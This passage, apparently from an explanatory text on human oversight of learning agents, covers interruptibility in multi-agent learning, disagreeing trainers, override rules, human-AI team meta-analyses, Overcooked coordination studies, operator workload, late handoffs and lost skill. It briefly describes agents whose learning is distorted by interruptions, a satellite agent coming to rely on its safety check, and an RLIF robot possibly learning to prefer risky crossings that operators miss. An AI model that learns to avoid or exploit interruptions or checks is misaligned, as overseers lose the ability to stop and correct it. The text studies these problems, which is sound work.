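Here θ is the probability that an agent obeys an attempted interruption, Q_t is the set of all the agents' current values, and a_t is the action as the learner records it. Joint-action learners that use Q-learning meet both conditions if they explore enough, but independent learners don't.

The proof uses two agents that earn 1 if they choose the same number and 0 otherwise. Suppose the second agent prefers 1, explores at random with probability ε, and always chooses 1 when interrupted. If the first agent chooses 0, it earns the reward with probability

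$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$$

With ε at 0.2, this is 10 per cent without interruptions and 1 per cent when θ is 0.9, so the first agent's estimate for choosing 0 depends on interruptions it cannot observe.

### Discarding interrupted experience

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent, after each step, whether anyone in the team was interrupted. The agents discard the interrupted steps and learn from the rest. In the warehouse, the second robot lifts on 90 per cent of the remaining turns, so the first robot again values lifting at 8.8. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners with this signal meet their definition.

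The proof requires the interruption to depend on the situation, not on the action the agent was about to take. Suppose the operator waits until the second robot chooses to lift, then stops nine out of ten attempts. Out of every 100 turns, 81 end in a stop, nine in a completed lift and ten in small loads. After the robots discard the stopped turns, the second robot seems to lift on nine of the remaining 19, or 47 per cent. The first robot then values lifting at about 3.7 and changes to small loads. The remaining data are still biased because the operator stopped only one kind of action.

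The method also discards a larger share of experience as teams grow. If operators interrupt each robot on 10 per cent of steps, independently of the others, a team of ten keeps 35 per cent of its experience and a team of 50 keeps about 0.5 per cent. The agents also lose any warning a stop gave, such as that the crate was about to fall.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proved these results for agents that store their values in tables, and ran no experiments with people or robots. They suggest that neural networks might learn too much from the states that interruptions push agents into, and propose giving more weight to experience from long uninterrupted periods.

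### When trainers disagree

All these methods assume that a team's feedback or advice has a consistent purpose, but trainers may want different things. Suppose one supervisor wants the crates moved and gives a bonus of 7 for lifting, while another worries about dropped crates and gives a penalty of 7 for lifting. If both supervisors train both robots, their feedback cancels out, and the robots learn as they would without it.

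The outcome is worse if each supervisor trains one robot. The first robot earns at least 5 for lifting, so it always lifts. The second earns at most 3 for lifting, so it always carries small loads.

| Who trains the robots | What they learn | Total task reward |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor who favours lifting trains both | Both lift | 20 |
| The supervisor who opposes lifting trains both | Both carry small loads | 8 |
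| Each supervisor trains one robot | One lifts alone | 2 |

Neither supervisor wanted a robot to lift alone. Either one's feedback would have produced a better result if the whole team had received it.

Preference learning can also hide a disagreement. If 60 per cent of comparisons favour lifting and 40 per cent favour small loads, the reward difference under the usual model is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An agent that maximises this reward will lift every time, so the 40 per cent weaken the learned preference without changing what the agent does.

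More comparisons won't help if the trainers want different things. The company can check this by recording who gave each judgement and showing people some clips twice. If each person answers consistently but people disagree with one another, the cause is a conflict over the goal rather than careless labelling. Someone with authority over the goal then has to settle it, preferably before the judgements are turned into a reward.

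The right to stop the robots needs a separate rule. Suppose five supervisors watch every lift, and each stops 5 per cent of safe lifts by mistake and 80 per cent of dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Safe lifts stopped | Dangerous lifts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one supervisor can stop a lift | 23% | 99.97% |
| Two supervisors must agree | 2% | 99.3% |

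If an override requires two people, waiting for the second could take longer than the crate takes to fall. The five people's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent if they are all watching the same video feed.

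## When shared control helps a team and when it hurts

Shared control can produce better results than the person working alone but worse results than the agent working alone. Suppose that out of 100 road crossings, a remote operator alone judges 80 correctly, a delivery robot alone judges 90 correctly, and the two together judge 85 correctly. The team does better than the operator, but the company would get better results by leaving the decision to the robot.

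*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it *human augmentation* when a team does better than the person alone, and *human-AI synergy* when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is the relevant standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Shared control gives the company five more correct judgements than the operator alone but five fewer than the AI alone, so it helps only if the company must have an operator.

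Synergy is a demanding standard, partly because it compares the team with whichever party, the person or the AI, did better alone. Researchers learn which one that was only after the experiment, while a company often has to choose beforehand. Even if the two are equally good, chance will put one ahead in any given experiment, so using the better score makes the baseline slightly too high.

### Results from many experiments

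Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare scores as different as accuracy and writing quality, they used Hedges' g, which is approximately

$$g = \frac{M_{\text{team}} - M_{\text{baseline}}}{SD}$$

where each M is an average score and SD is the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.64 means that the average team does better than about 74 per cent of people working alone.

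The same researchers later built a system of AI agents that finds studies, extracts their results and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's findings from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The table gives the average g from each analysis, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
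|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than the better party alone. The 2024 analysis found that the team beat both parties when people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Teams also did worse than the better party on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They seemed to do better on creative tasks such as writing (+0.19), but the interval for that gain ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so it may be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

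In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. This resembles level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the averages provide little evidence about takeovers or about autonomy that changes during a task. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average g was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

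In the 2026 analysis, which has more evidence on this point, dividing the work between person and agent was associated with larger gains over the person alone and with better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone. But studies in which the work was divided may also differ from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Their estimate of synergy also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Without eight unusual experiments, the loss shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20, though it remains statistically significant. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. The two analyses agree, which is reassuring, but an average over such varied tasks is a poor guide to any particular team.

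### One person and one learning agent

Much of the evidence on people working with reinforcement learning agents comes from the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20. Each player controls one cook, so the game tests how well an agent works alongside a person rather than how well a person can override it.

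An agent can learn this game by *self-play*, practising with copies of itself. Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. But in a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses a route that yields a reward of 8 if its partner makes the best reply, but the partner chooses differently and both get 1, the worst possible result.

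The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to cook alongside this model. In the main test, 60 people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. In some cases, it did better with a person than two people did together.

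The self-play agents failed in recognisable ways. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot, so an agent would wait there for a soup while the person filled the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would move in the same direction and kept colliding with people who did not, and the person usually had to give way. People learned to work around these patterns, which may explain why the self-play agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated partner.

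#### Training with more varied partners

Recording people is slow and expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoided recording them by using Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with many self-play agents and with earlier, less skilled versions of them. People strongly preferred this agent to the alternatives. But training with partners of varied skill doesn't cover every way partners can differ. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a Fictitious Co-Play agent whose partner wanted to make tomato soup. The agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

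Another approach, CoMeDi, looks for partners that follow different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, in which only the CoMeDi agent beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. The statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.045), and the test covered only one kitchen.

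In most of this work, researchers trained and tested agents in the same kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They first trained a set of agents by self-play in computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to cooperate with them. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on its partner's actions.

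Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with AI partners in two kitchens that were new to their agent. The agent scored higher than five earlier types of agent, most of which had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The experiment does not show whether people would have done better alone.

#### Why the agents fail, and who does the work

Researchers disagree about why self-play agents do badly with people. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, attribute the failures largely to new partners leading the agent into states it never met in training. Practice in such states removes much of the problem, and they conclude that the original Overcooked game is unsuitable for testing cooperation with new partners. Carroll and colleagues had thought a similar explanation unlikely, because a planning program that could handle any state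 also did badly when it misjudged its partner.

Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler test that bears on this dispute, in which two agents had to meet at one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play with many goal locations coped with new locations, but when its partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners. Training in many environments was therefore not enough to prepare it for new partners. However, varied partners also lead an agent into more states, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

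A team can also score highly while cooperating poorly, because in some kitchens one cook can do everything while the other stands idle. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how often one cook's action makes the other's possible, such as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The exchange must contribute to a finished soup, and passing the same onion back and forth does not count.

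By this measure, the agents they tested with people often failed to cooperate, even when the team's score was high. A person may compensate for an agent that does not adapt, and the agent then gets credit for the person's work. Comparing the team's score with that of the person alone would help reveal this. (A low count is not always bad, since two cooks who work separately may be faster than two who keep passing onions.)

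People's experience with a task also affects how well a team does. When 40 people played a game with agents in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), their scores were generally lower than those of two agents playing together, which the paper attributes to differences in how well people knew the game. If only the score matters, two agents may therefore be the better team.

### One person and many robots

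A delivery company will rarely want one operator for every robot. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can safely run without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator must attend to it before moving on:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

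If a robot can run safely for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others while it runs, so the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. If each robot needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3. It returns to five if the robots can run safely for 120 seconds, or if a clearer display halves the attention each one needs.

Fan-out is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that no two robots need the operator at the same time. Five robots that each need 15 seconds in every 75 take up all of the operator's time. Fan-out also doesn't measure how many deliveries succeed. An operator may have time for five robots and still make worse decisions than the robots would alone, so the company needs to compare the team's results with those of the robots working without an operator.

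### Several people and several robots

In a larger team, someone has to decide who supervises which robot and how much each robot does alone. In *Initial Task Assignment in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) train a system to make these decisions together. In their simulation, drones and ground robots photograph sites that may be hazardous. The system assigns sites to robots, then decides whether each robot travels and takes photographs alone or with an operator. Finally, it chooses whether the robot or a person judges each photograph.

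The system makes all these choices before the mission begins. *Adaptive Task Allocation in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version, ATA-HRL, that can also revise them as people tire or robots break down. At each step, one policy decides whether to reassign tasks, and another decides how. The training reward penalises frequent or drastic changes. Because nobody can measure fatigue precisely, the system learns to estimate it from hours worked and each person's cognitive ability.

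Yuan and colleagues tested ATA-HRL with two team sizes, six people with eight robots and 12 people with 16 robots, in 500 new scenarios for each. It scored higher than three other allocation methods. However, all the people were simulated, and none of the three methods used fixed autonomy, people alone or robots alone. Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* that ATA-HRL had outperformed fixed-autonomy baselines, but the experiments do not show this.

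The simulation's assumptions also decide when shared control helps. Wang and colleagues gave their drones the following abilities.

| Who controls the drone | Speed | Image quality | Chance that the drone judges an easy site correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with a low-skilled operator | 10 m/s | Low | 50% |
| Drone alone, or with a medium-skilled operator | 15 m/s | Medium | 60% |
| Drone with a highly skilled operator | 22 m/s | Upper-medium | 70% |

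A highly skilled operator therefore always improves the drone's flying and photography, and a low-skilled one always makes them worse. A medium-skilled operator changes neither, but still spends time on the task. This setup is a reasonable way to test an allocation method, but it can't measure how much real operators help.

The model also gives people an advantage in judging photographs. They have to decide whether or not a site is hazardous, so guessing would be right half the time, and the simulated people never do worse than that. A robot judging a hard site from a medium-quality image is right only 20 per cent of the time, so reversing its answers would make them right 80 per cent of the time. ATA-HRL uses the same probabilities, so its human operators are valuable partly because the robot can do much worse than guessing.

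### Workload

Too many robots can overload an operator. Wang and colleagues represent this with a formula based on earlier models of human operators. The probability that a person judges a site correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\lambda\,E_f\,E_w\,E_d$$

where η and λ represent the person's cognitive ability and skill, and the other terms represent fatigue, workload and the difficulty of the site. E_w is 1 when the person is busy between 45 and 65 per cent of the time and falls to about 0.5 when they are busy all the time.

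In the fan-out example, this formula gives a higher P with three robots than with five. With three, the operator is busy for 45 of every 75 seconds, or 60 per cent of the time. For a fresh, skilled operator with an ηλ of 0.36, P is then about 86 per cent at an easy site. With five, the operator is always busy and P falls to 68 per cent. After four hours of work, E_f has fallen from 1 to 0.1, and P is only about 54 per cent even with three robots.

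The formula gives the same 68 per cent for an operator who has nothing to do. Reducing workload can therefore hurt as well as help, and a company that made its robots more independent might have to give each operator more robots. But these effects are assumptions built into the simulation, not measurements, so the figures are illustrations and shouldn't be read as a guide to staffing.

Tests with people also suggest that effort isn't always harmful. The volunteers in Sheidlower and colleagues' painting study found adjustable control more demanding than fixed styles, yet most preferred it. Erdogan and colleagues report that directing two robot arms in plain language took people little effort, as measured by a standard workload questionnaire. But low effort alone doesn't show that a team does well, because an operator who approves everything without looking also finds the job easy.

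### Late handoffs

A person who would make the right decision can't help if control reaches them too late. This happened in real use with the first version of the Electric Elves, in which assistants waited for absent users while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

Delays can also arise when every operator is at their desk. Suppose one operator supervises five robots. Each robot runs for 60 seconds on average before it needs help, which takes 15 seconds on average, and both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions. Several robots will sometimes need help at once, so a robot will wait about 19 seconds on average for the operator. With three robots, the average wait is about seven seconds. Either wait is safe for a robot that asks for help at the kerb, but not for one that is already in the road.

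Slow checks are more dangerous when many agents act at once. If hundreds of software agents work through the night and nobody reviews their actions until morning, a correct decision to stop them may come too late to prevent the damage.

More frequent handoffs can make a team perform worse. When Yuan and colleagues removed the policy that decides whether to reassign tasks, so that the system reassigned them at every step, the simulated teams did worse. Each transfer interrupts work, so it helps only if the new arrangement is enough of an improvement to make up for the interruption.

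Another response is to automate urgent decisions. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues describe satellites with a safety check between the learned policy and the thrusters. The operator sets limits in advance, and the check changes any command that would break them. The operator can still override the satellite, but urgent corrections do not have to wait for a person. Hobbs and colleagues tested the algorithms but left studies with operators to later work, so they have not shown that operators would set good limits or notice bad ones.

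### Misplaced trust

When a person makes the final decision, the team's success depends on when that person trusts the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, including detecting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
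| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. By a rough calculation, if the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, they would disagree on about 48 per cent of the reviews. To reach 69 per cent accuracy overall, people would have to side with the correct party in about 60 per cent of these disagreements, whereas always siding with the AI would have been right in 69 per cent of them.

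By the same calculation, people chose correctly in about 86 per cent of disagreements about birds, whereas always trusting themselves would have been right 61 per cent of the time. However, other differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. People may find the AI's mistakes easier to see with birds than with reviews, whatever their own skill.

People also lose accuracy when they ignore good advice, so trusting the AI less does not always help. Telling people more about the AI has mixed results. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence significantly changed team performance. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but this was an association across different studies. The gain was also measured against the person working alone, and an explanation can increase it simply by leading people to follow an AI that is usually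 better than they are.

Trust can also change as people use a system. For instance, approval fatigue among Claude Code's testers grew within a single session. A team that benefits from shared control on its first day may therefore need to be tested again later, particularly if the AI is so reliable that people have few reasons to stay alert.

### Lost skill

People who rely on an agent may lose, or never learn, the skills they need to take over from it. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a 2025 study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which found that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. This finding is about pupils learning a skill, so it isn't direct evidence that experienced operators lose theirs. It is also limited to AI without guardrails, so a tool designed to teach might not do the same harm.

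Vaccaro and colleagues say that the estimates in their 2026 analysis do not establish effects on learning or on whether people keep their skills. This gap also affects the choice of baseline, because experiments usually compare the team with people who have not spent months relying on the agent. If skills do fade, an operator who suddenly has to work alone after a year of shared control will do worse than that baseline suggests.

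A learning agent can also fail to learn a skill that something else supplies. Hobbs and colleagues found that a satellite agent trained with an automatic safety check could come to depend on it, leaving the check to take over in risky states instead of learning to fly safely. Penalizing the agent each time the check intervened could prevent this.

RLIF penalises an agent when a human takes over, so it could teach a delivery robot to prefer traffic if its operator missed most of the dangerous crossings. An automatic check is less likely to have this effect because it examines every command, so the agent's surest way to avoid the penalty is to stay within the limits. The check still depends on someone having chosen the right limits.

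Every month, the company could have each human operator judge a sample of recorded crossings without seeing the robot's advice, and compare the results with those from before the robots arrived. A falling score would show that the operators were becoming less able to take over, even if the team as a whole was still doing well.
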